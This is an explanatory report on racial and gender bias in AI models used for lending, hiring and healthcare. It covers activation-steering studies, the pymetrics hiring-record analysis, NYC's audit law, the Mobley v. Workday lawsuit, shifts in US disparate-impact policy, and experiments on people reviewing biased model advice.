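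The length of the list is probably not the whole explanation. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found a race feature in two older Gemma models using lists of the same length. The study used hospital discharge notes, which contain many more clues to race than a name does. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

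Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. The effects were large partly because the researchers favoured strengths that produced more "yes" answers, as long as the text stayed fluent. Still, the feature for Black patients was linked with violence in a way that the feature for white patients was not.

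### Steering beyond what occurs in use

Changing the name moves the representation by about 1% on average. A strength of 40 moves it 40 times as far, or by about 40%. In the matched-pair test, which corresponds to a strength of 1, swapping the names changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions.

Other experiments give reason to distrust steering this strong, because it may produce a behavior without recreating the state the model is in when it does the same thing without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the changes that occur when a model switches from one task to another. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as large in another. Vectors of natural size had little effect.

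*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one way this can mislead researchers. A model may contain "hidden pathways", parts that stay inactive on all normal inputs but affect the output when someone pushes the representation far enough. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that strong steering can also damage a model's general abilities, which seems to have happened to Llama in the mortgage test.

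The reversals in Gemma could come from a hidden pathway or from a very small bias that steering magnified. Suppose the approved applications exceed the threshold by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a Black-associated name lowers the score by 0.1. Steering at strength 40 would lower it by 40 times as much, or 4, and reverse every approval. The name alone would reverse only the approvals within 0.1 of the threshold, which is one in 40, or about 10 of the 409 in the full test. The gap in approval rates would be about 0.7 percentage points.

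Tripathy and Buckmann measured a gap of 0.13 points, and a gap of 0.7 is barely within their margin of error. They also found no significant difference in how confidently the model decided, but they compared the two groups as a whole instead of pair by pair, which makes small differences harder to detect. A small bias is therefore possible, but its effect would be far smaller than the near-total reversal under steering.

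Smaller pushes would help distinguish the two explanations. If the effect is a magnified small bias, the model's score should fall steadily as the strength rises from 1. If it comes from a hidden pathway, the score should change little until the push becomes unnaturally large. Researchers can also check whether a steered representation resembles normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 and found that its steered representations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. A push at right angles to the representation, with 40% of its length, would reduce the similarity to 1/√(1 + 0.4²), or about 0.93. Researchers could also follow a curved path through naturally occurring states instead of pushing in a straight line, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*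 (2026) proposes.

### Whether post-training suppresses or removes bias

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that post-training made Gemma's decisions fair by suppressing a bias without removing it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the model approved every application before post-training, whatever the name or credit score, which left no earlier bias for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the role of post-training remains unclear.

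Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues measured gender bias in Llama 3.1 8B before and after training against it in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026). They gave the model openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and recorded whether it continued with a woman or a man. On a scale from −1 (always a man) to 1 (always a woman), "electrician" scored −0.90. After they fine-tuned the model on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce this bias, the score was −0.17. Inside the model, however, the gap between "female" and "male" professions shrank only slightly and remained larger than chance would explain.

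The fine-tuning also did not reduce bias in bedtime stories about people in the same professions. Since the association was still there when the task changed, what remains inside a model matters in practice.

To test whether the original model used the association, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the direction that represented gender from its activations. The spread between professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08. Removing a direction that is naturally present avoids the problem of exaggerated pushes. But the test measured how often the model wrote words such as "she" and "he", and a model without a representation of gender could hardly match those words to professions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether gender would affect a loan decision.

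Models that process images show a similar pattern. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, yet some of them answered "male" when they had to choose a gender and the image left it unclear. The imbalance existed before post-training, which increased it. The output was biased too, but in a different direction from the internal association.

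Post-training can also weaken a model's representation of race and make its answers worse. In the word association tests, the post-trained Llama models treated "black" and "white" mainly as colours. When Sun and colleagues replaced the representations of the two words with ones taken from a phrase about race, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This fits their view that a model must represent race to apply what it has learned about racism, although the original answers may not have been about people.

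"Suppressed" can therefore mean several things. A model may hold an association that still affects some tasks, or one that affects none now but could after a change. It may also hold neutral information about a group that becomes a bias only under an extreme intervention. Tripathy and Buckmann found that changing the prompt or training a model further can make latent bias affect its decisions. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) also found biased preferences behind the refusals of ten models.

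### When group information affects decisions

Researchers can test whether a model normally uses group information by swapping representations between real inputs instead of exaggerating them. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this with two small models that openly discriminated in invented university admissions and hiring cases. One of them, Gemma 2B, admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. The researchers looked for a part of the representation that held the race suggested by the applicant's name, replaced it with the same part from another applicant's file, and checked whether the decision matched the one the model would make if it read the other name. It did in 74% to 85% of cases.

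Because every value came from a real file, this is better evidence of normal use than a push 40 times the natural size. However, the replaced part made up about a quarter of Gemma's representation and a third of Llama's, so it probably contained more than race. The replacement also worked poorly when the prompt's format changed, so a vector that represents race in one mortgage form may not represent it in another.

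*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested thousands of models trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, measuring how accurately patients' age, sex and race could be predicted from each model's representations. Models whose representations contained more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of up to 0.82. Models with less of it were often fairer on images from other hospitals.

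An experiment in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) suggests that group information sometimes causes the gaps, which a correlation alone can't establish. When Askari and Golnari erased age, sex and race from the representations of X-ray models, the rates at which the models called ill patients healthy differed less between age groups.

Erasing all group information from a model's representations can create new unfairness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if representations look the same in both groups, the model must give both groups positive results at the same rate. That forces errors when the true rates differ, as it did for the bank that brought both approval rates to 50%. The two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between the true rates. For example, if 30% of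 one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the error rates total at least 20 percentage points.

In Parikh and colleagues' experiments on one set of Dutch records, making the representations alike across groups cut the gap in positive predictions from 30 points to 1, but increased the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. A gentler method, which made representations alike only among people with the same true outcome, reduced the error gap to 3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. They conclude that models often hold more group information than necessary, which is a risk, but that removing all of it is the wrong aim.

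### Harmless information and practical risk

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) defines direct racial discrimination much like disparate treatment, in that it requires worse treatment because of race. By that standard, Gemma did not measurably discriminate in the original mortgage test. A model may also need group information for legitimate tasks such as translating pronouns or recognising a complaint about racism. If a lender uses one fixed prompt, keeps the same model and has tested its decisions on many realistic files, an internal difference that changes none of those decisions does not harm applicants.

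The risk grows when the lender changes something. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, adding realistic details about the employer made Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the mortgage experiment, favour Black candidates. This was the opposite of the bias the mortgage steering suggested. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute Tripathy and Buckmann, but an auditor who relied on their steering result might have guarded against the wrong bias.

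Latent bias also matters when a company uses a model's representations directly, as in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings. In such cases, post-training that only makes the model's answers fairer does little to protect applicants.

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require companies to show that adding group differences to a model's activations does not systematically change its decisions. This would be too strict as a pass-or-fail rule unless it limited the size of the added differences, because a large enough change to the activations can alter the output of a model that treats applicants fairly in every real case. The test would be more informative if the added differences were no larger than those found among real applications, and if their effects were compared with those of random changes of the same size. A lender whose model failed would know which traits to examine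 first, and could then use matched applications in its own prompts to check whether any decisions change.

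## Records of hiring algorithms in real use

Tests with invented applicants can isolate the effect of a name, but they can't show how often real applicants lose out. Measuring this requires records from employers or the vendors that screen applicants for them, and few companies share any. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from one vendor, pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

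The models in these records score people on how they play online games. The results show how bias can go unnoticed when one vendor screens applicants for many jobs. They can't show how often a language model rejects people in real use, because these models are not language models and don't process résumés.

### From games to a recommendation

Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who currently work for the employer in that role from random players in the pymetrics database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the analysis, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

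The label therefore records whether a person already holds the job, not how well they do it, so the model can reproduce an employer's past hiring pattern by using gameplay as a proxy.

pymetrics knew about this risk and tried to remove bias from every model it built. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven of the models and found that their training included a constraint against unequal selection rates.

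On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for a recruiter to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat applications that were not recommended as rejected.

### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. Group B's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. This is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the US guideline on hiring.

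A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so Bommasani and colleagues also required statistical significance. Their test divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, p is 0.4, the standard error is 0.069 and z is 2.9. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant at the usual 5% level. If each group had 20 applicants and the employer selected 10 and 6 of them, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be only 1.3.

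The researchers ran hundreds of such tests, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the results ranked 1 through k as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions it flags should be false alarms.

### A pass overall and failures in individual jobs

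Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

But the guideline applies to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues analysed positions one by one, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and found that many of the remaining positions failed it.

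| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. (The 26% that Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives as the share of applicants is actually the share of applications.) Asian applicants sent 14.74% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants.

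If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, another 29,320 of 115,317 applications would have passed, which implies a gap of about 25 points.

Chance can't explain most of the adverse impact. The test exaggerates gaps slightly, because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and a small group can come first by luck. But this exaggeration would affect white applicants too, and the analysis found adverse impact on them in only four positions.

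### How pooling hides a gap

The overall rate can look fine if the employer in the example also fills a larger job, for which it selects both groups equally.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 240 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 290 of 500 | 270 of 500 | 0.93 |

Group B has no advantage in the second job to offset its disadvantage in the first. The second job is larger, so it dilutes the gap when the two are pooled. The pooled difference is not statistically significant, with a z of about 1.3, although the first job fails both parts of the test by itself.

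Stanford HAI explains the pymetrics result differently, using a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Such opposite gaps can cancel out, as they did across occupations in the Bocconi experiment. But large reversals seem to have been rare at pymetrics, since white applicants faced adverse impact in so few positions. Dilution probably did more to hide the problem, though smaller gaps in the other direction may have contributed.

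It is unclear from the records why the attempts to remove bias did not prevent these gaps, because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed each model. A developer can only check a model on people who have already played the games, and later applicants for a particular job may differ from them. Some employers' staff may also have been too similar to one another to make good training examples.

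### Gaps in the records

About 62% of applicants did not state that they belonged to one of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues could not count those people, or test positions where too few had answered, so they expect their totals to be too low. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may perform differently from people who don't, and positions with enough answers may not be typical.

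The researchers also applied a US standard to worldwide hiring. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country (more than half gave none), and the most common city was London. So not every position in the table is a potential violation of US law.

The 0.5 cutoff is another simplification, because some clients split recommended applicants into two categories and others divided all applicants into five tiers. An employer that interviewed only the top tier would have had a different, possibly worse, impact ratio.

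The records include the models' recommendations, but not who was hired or how well anyone would have done the job. So they can't show how many of the roughly 40,000 extra applications would have led to a job, or whether a model with smaller gaps would have chosen staff equally well. They also don't show the kind of unequal treatment that a matched-pair test is designed to detect. As far as the records show, two people who played the games identically got the same score from the same model, whatever their race.

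The records end in 2022, a few months after another company acquired pymetrics. Many employers now use language models to screen résumés, and no comparable records exist for those models.

### Rejection by every employer

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms. This might cause the same people to fail everywhere they apply. pymetrics reused each person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. In 42 cases, different employers also used the same model.

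Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the figures would be about 3% and less than 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than independence would produce.

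Some of that excess would occur without any shared vendor, because a weak applicant can fail at several companies that judge independently. For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejection there was no more common than chance would predict. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the experiment had no weak applicants for several firms to reject independently. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics came from relying on one vendor.

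A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected people were not simply unemployable. When pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. When the researchers limited the choice to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if the decisions had been independent.

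Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. Suppose two firms with one vacancy each choose among three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, which leaves one person without a job, just as if the firms had ranked the candidates differently. Even with a shared ranking, the second firm may hire someone the first rejected, because the top candidate has already taken a job. If rankings are drawn at random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left jobless under either system.

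This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, since a recommendation from pymetrics doesn't create a vacancy. It is less reassuring about who gets rejected. Firms hire repeatedly, and a shared ranking can put the same person last each time, while varied rankings would spread the rejections across more people.

Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to do more harm to a particular group either. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that this group loses out, but if none does, sharing guarantees that no group ends up entirely at the bottom. They add that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics records support this, because one dataset revealed gaps at many employers, but only after the vendor agreed to hand it over.

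### New York City's required audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. It took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must have their tool independently audited every year, post the results and notify candidates that they use it, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law does not set a minimum impact ratio.

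The audits compare selection rates by race and gender, so they would not reveal a penalty for age or disability. They could also miss most of what Bommasani and colleagues found. City guidance allows a vendor to give the auditor historical data from several employers, and the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of it. An auditor who pooled the pymetrics records this way would publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and not detect the 82 positions where they faced adverse impact.

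A better audit would report each position separately. However, many jobs attract too few applicants from a group for a reliable test, and an employer could use the small numbers as an excuse for finding no bias. An auditor could reduce this problem by combining similar jobs that use the same model, while keeping different kinds of work, such as warehouse and finance jobs, apart.

Audits also can't reveal bias if employers don't conduct them. Employers have some discretion over whether their tool falls under the law, which makes it hard to tell exempt employers from those ignoring their duty. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks, according to DLA Piper's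 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the department had found one potential violation, while the comptroller's team found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a summary of the review by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These cases most need outside enforcement, because applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The city has promised improvements.

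### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose information that an audit leaves out. The most prominent US case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday. He says that because of his race, age and disability, he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software.

Workday sells software and does not hire its customers' staff, so the court first had to decide whether rejected applicants could sue it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Employers still face legal risk too. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the pymetrics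 analysis, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the legal risk lies with the hiring firm.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action against Workday. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she said the central issue was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on them, and that shared evidence could answer this regardless of how much each employer relied on the system's recommendations. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

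Workday is trying to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to prevent wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings of November 10. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer switches on and configures the features separately. It adds that the case data contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The court has made no findings on these arguments. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

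People who join a lawsuit over rejections will naturally report rejections whether or not an employer had enabled a disputed feature, which weakens one of Workday's arguments. The company points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled such a feature and nearly 500 that had not. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer, but the applicants' ages are missing.

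The pymetrics analysis could help either side in the Workday case. The gaps it found varied greatly from job to job, which supports Workday's view that a court should judge each job separately. It also shows that a vendor's products can have an adverse impact in many jobs while its overall rates look acceptable, so acceptable overall rates would not prove that Workday's products have no adverse impact.

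### Federal enforcement of disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, the kind that such evidence supports. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to abandon disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, declared in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids discrimination at work.

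The opinion argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a lawsuit over disparate impact, or discard them because of the candidates' race. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII.

Under the opinion, disparate impact matters only when it strongly suggests intentional discrimination. Hiring practices count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. An applicant must show that the specific practice caused the disparate impact and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

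The pymetrics evidence would satisfy only part of this standard. The recommendations come directly from a model, so the source of the gap is clear. But Bommasani and colleagues can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers as well, and an ordinary applicant would know far less than they do. The opinion also creates a risk for vendors that try to reduce bias, because it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that adjusts a model to narrow a racial gap has roughly that purpose.

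Charlotte Burrows takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. She argues that the legal standard for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. The disagreement is partly about who should have to produce evidence. Vendors and employers hold the scores and the hiring results, so presuming that a test is job-related puts the burden of producing evidence on the people with the least information.

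The opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, so cases such as Mobley's can continue. The government is also withdrawing the guidelines. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, removed references to them from its hiring rules. The EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

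Without the guidelines, researchers could still calculate an impact ratio, but a value below 0.8 would have much less official weight. Employers would also have less reason to check for a low ratio, because no federal agency would ask for it and a written record of a racial gap could help a private plaintiff.

### European rules and access to data

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before anyone has proved harm. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so the 2026 date may no longer apply.

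These duties would not automatically reveal the pymetrics pattern either. The Act has no four-fifths rule, and a provider that checked only its overall selection rates could miss the same gaps. The Act's record-keeping requirement may be more useful, since an investigator could use the records to analyse each job separately.

On December 8, 2026, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could never have revealed repeated rejections. But the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, and an unusual mix of workers could have prompted a closer look at a company's screening software.

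Researchers still depend on vendors to share data voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues' access to the pymetrics data ended in December 2025, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing. They want legislators to consider mandatory access, citing an EU law that already requires very large online platforms to share data with researchers.

Such a law would need to cover the models as well as the records. The simulation of 939 applicants was possible only because pymetrics could rerun its old models and get the same scores. If a vendor could rerun a language model that reads résumés in the same way, an auditor could run matched-pair tests on real applications. Providers often replace their models, so the vendor would have to keep the version and prompt used for the original decision.

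## Experiments on people who review a model's recommendations

A person who reviews a model's recommendations can follow a biased one, correct it, or add a bias of their own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, even when it is wrong. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore advice that would have improved their decisions.

A better model can make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua that found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality model, but when they were given a higher-quality one, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

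Even an attentive reviewer is unlikely to notice a small bias, because they don't see a matching file from another group to compare with each one, and the model's stated reasons may omit what influenced its decision. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 47% of another, equally qualified group. A reviewer who kept a tally would need about 4,350 files from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. At 20 files a day, that would take nearly two years. The tally would also miss anyone the software rejected before a person saw their file.

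### Choosing candidates with biased advice

The University of Washington experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people follow racially biased hiring advice. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then picked three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, partly to check that participants were paying attention.

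Each participant made one choice without advice and then three with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the same kind of embedding models that had favoured white names in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé rankings. They also tested bias in the opposite direction. The 16 occupations included well-paid ones, such as sales engineer, and poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

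Participants picked three people, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The table compares how often the model favoured white candidates with the researchers' statistical estimate of how often participants gave white candidates two places.

| Recommendations | Model, high-paid jobs | People, high-paid jobs | Model, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
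| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favour other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The 90% is the chance that white candidates got the majority of places, not their share of them. It means each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had 55%, for an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderately biased advice on high-paid jobs, the chances were about 88% and 63%, for a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths guideline.

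Wilson and colleagues conclude that people treat all groups equally when they get no biased advice. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people follow biased advice. For low-paid jobs, the figures without advice and with neutral advice differ by 12 points, but this was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference.

The setting also made it easy to follow the model's advice. The qualified candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by letting the model choose between them, and the payment was the same whatever they chose. The experiment shows that a model's advice can decide the choice between similar candidates, but not that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of it. Most participants were not professional recruiters. The researchers also excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants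 picked the unqualified candidate.

Even participants who called the advice unimportant could be strongly influenced by it. Severe advice that matched racial stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but equally severe advice that contradicted the stereotypes changed them by 49. They may have recognised and resisted the familiar prejudice. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers could miss a model's preference for a group they don't expect it to favour.

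### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with people who do this kind of work. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, which is described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

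The applicants were 528 real people who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which the experimenters tripled, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then made 12 choices between pairs of applicants, using each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Professionals in human resources earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if the applicant had repaid more.

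About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model trained without those two traits. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

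Even when the model gave one applicant a much better grade than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), they also didn't rate the fair model as fairer, and people who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely than the others to have followed it.

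The advice still influenced who got chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic model made everyone less likely to choose Italians overall. Its effect on the selection of women is less certain, because the conference paper reports that the preference for women became a preference for men, while the full report's detailed analysis describes such a reversal only among male professionals.

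Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion and say that professionals overrode the fair model to favour the applicants they preferred. But the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as with no model. They seem to have kept their existing biases, and there is little sign that they used overrides as a new way to discriminate.

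Reviewers also got worse results by ignoring the advice. Lenders with the generic model got back about 110 points per 100 lent, and would have got 120 by following it. In hiring, the chosen applicants solved about 60 sums, compared with 65 for those the model recommended. These gains are probably overstated, because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants they then graded. But they illustrate a conflict for an employer who wants reviewers to be independent, since the generic model was both more accurate and more discriminatory than the other.

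### Why one group followed and the other didn't

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap between 90% and 55%. The Washington participants had to read résumés under a time limit and choose between candidates who were nearly equal. The professionals had a short table of facts and could disagree with the model about how much each fact should count. They had also written down their own preferences before seeing any advice, which may have made them more likely to stick to them.

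Knowing about the bias may also help, but it isn't enough. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people saw biased recommendations about German and Turkish candidates, and relied on them less when they noticed the bias. In the Commission's experiment, everyone who used the generic model had read a warning about it, but its recommendations still shifted their choices towards Germans.

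Later interviews with thirteen of the professionals suggest another reason why reviewers accept biased recommendations. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. If a company has always hired a certain kind of person, such a reviewer may think a biased recommendation is what the company wants.

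### Recruiters who partly corrected a model

Records from real recruiting give the best evidence that reviewers can reduce a bias. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a model recommended 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could use or skip this list, and could also search the database by hand. They contacted about 23 people per job on average. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

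The table gives the selection rate of the available women divided by that of the available men.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Model's top choices, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when recruiters used the list and also searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the model's top choices. They can't have done this by picking at random, because the full lists for these jobs had a ratio of only 0.66. It is unclear how they did it without knowing anyone's gender, but they may have valued qualifications that the model underrated, or guessed gender from the text of the CVs.

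Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone, since 0.85 is the highest ratio. This conclusion is less certain because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on a job's difficulty or industry. The jobs for which they used it may have suited more of the women in the database.

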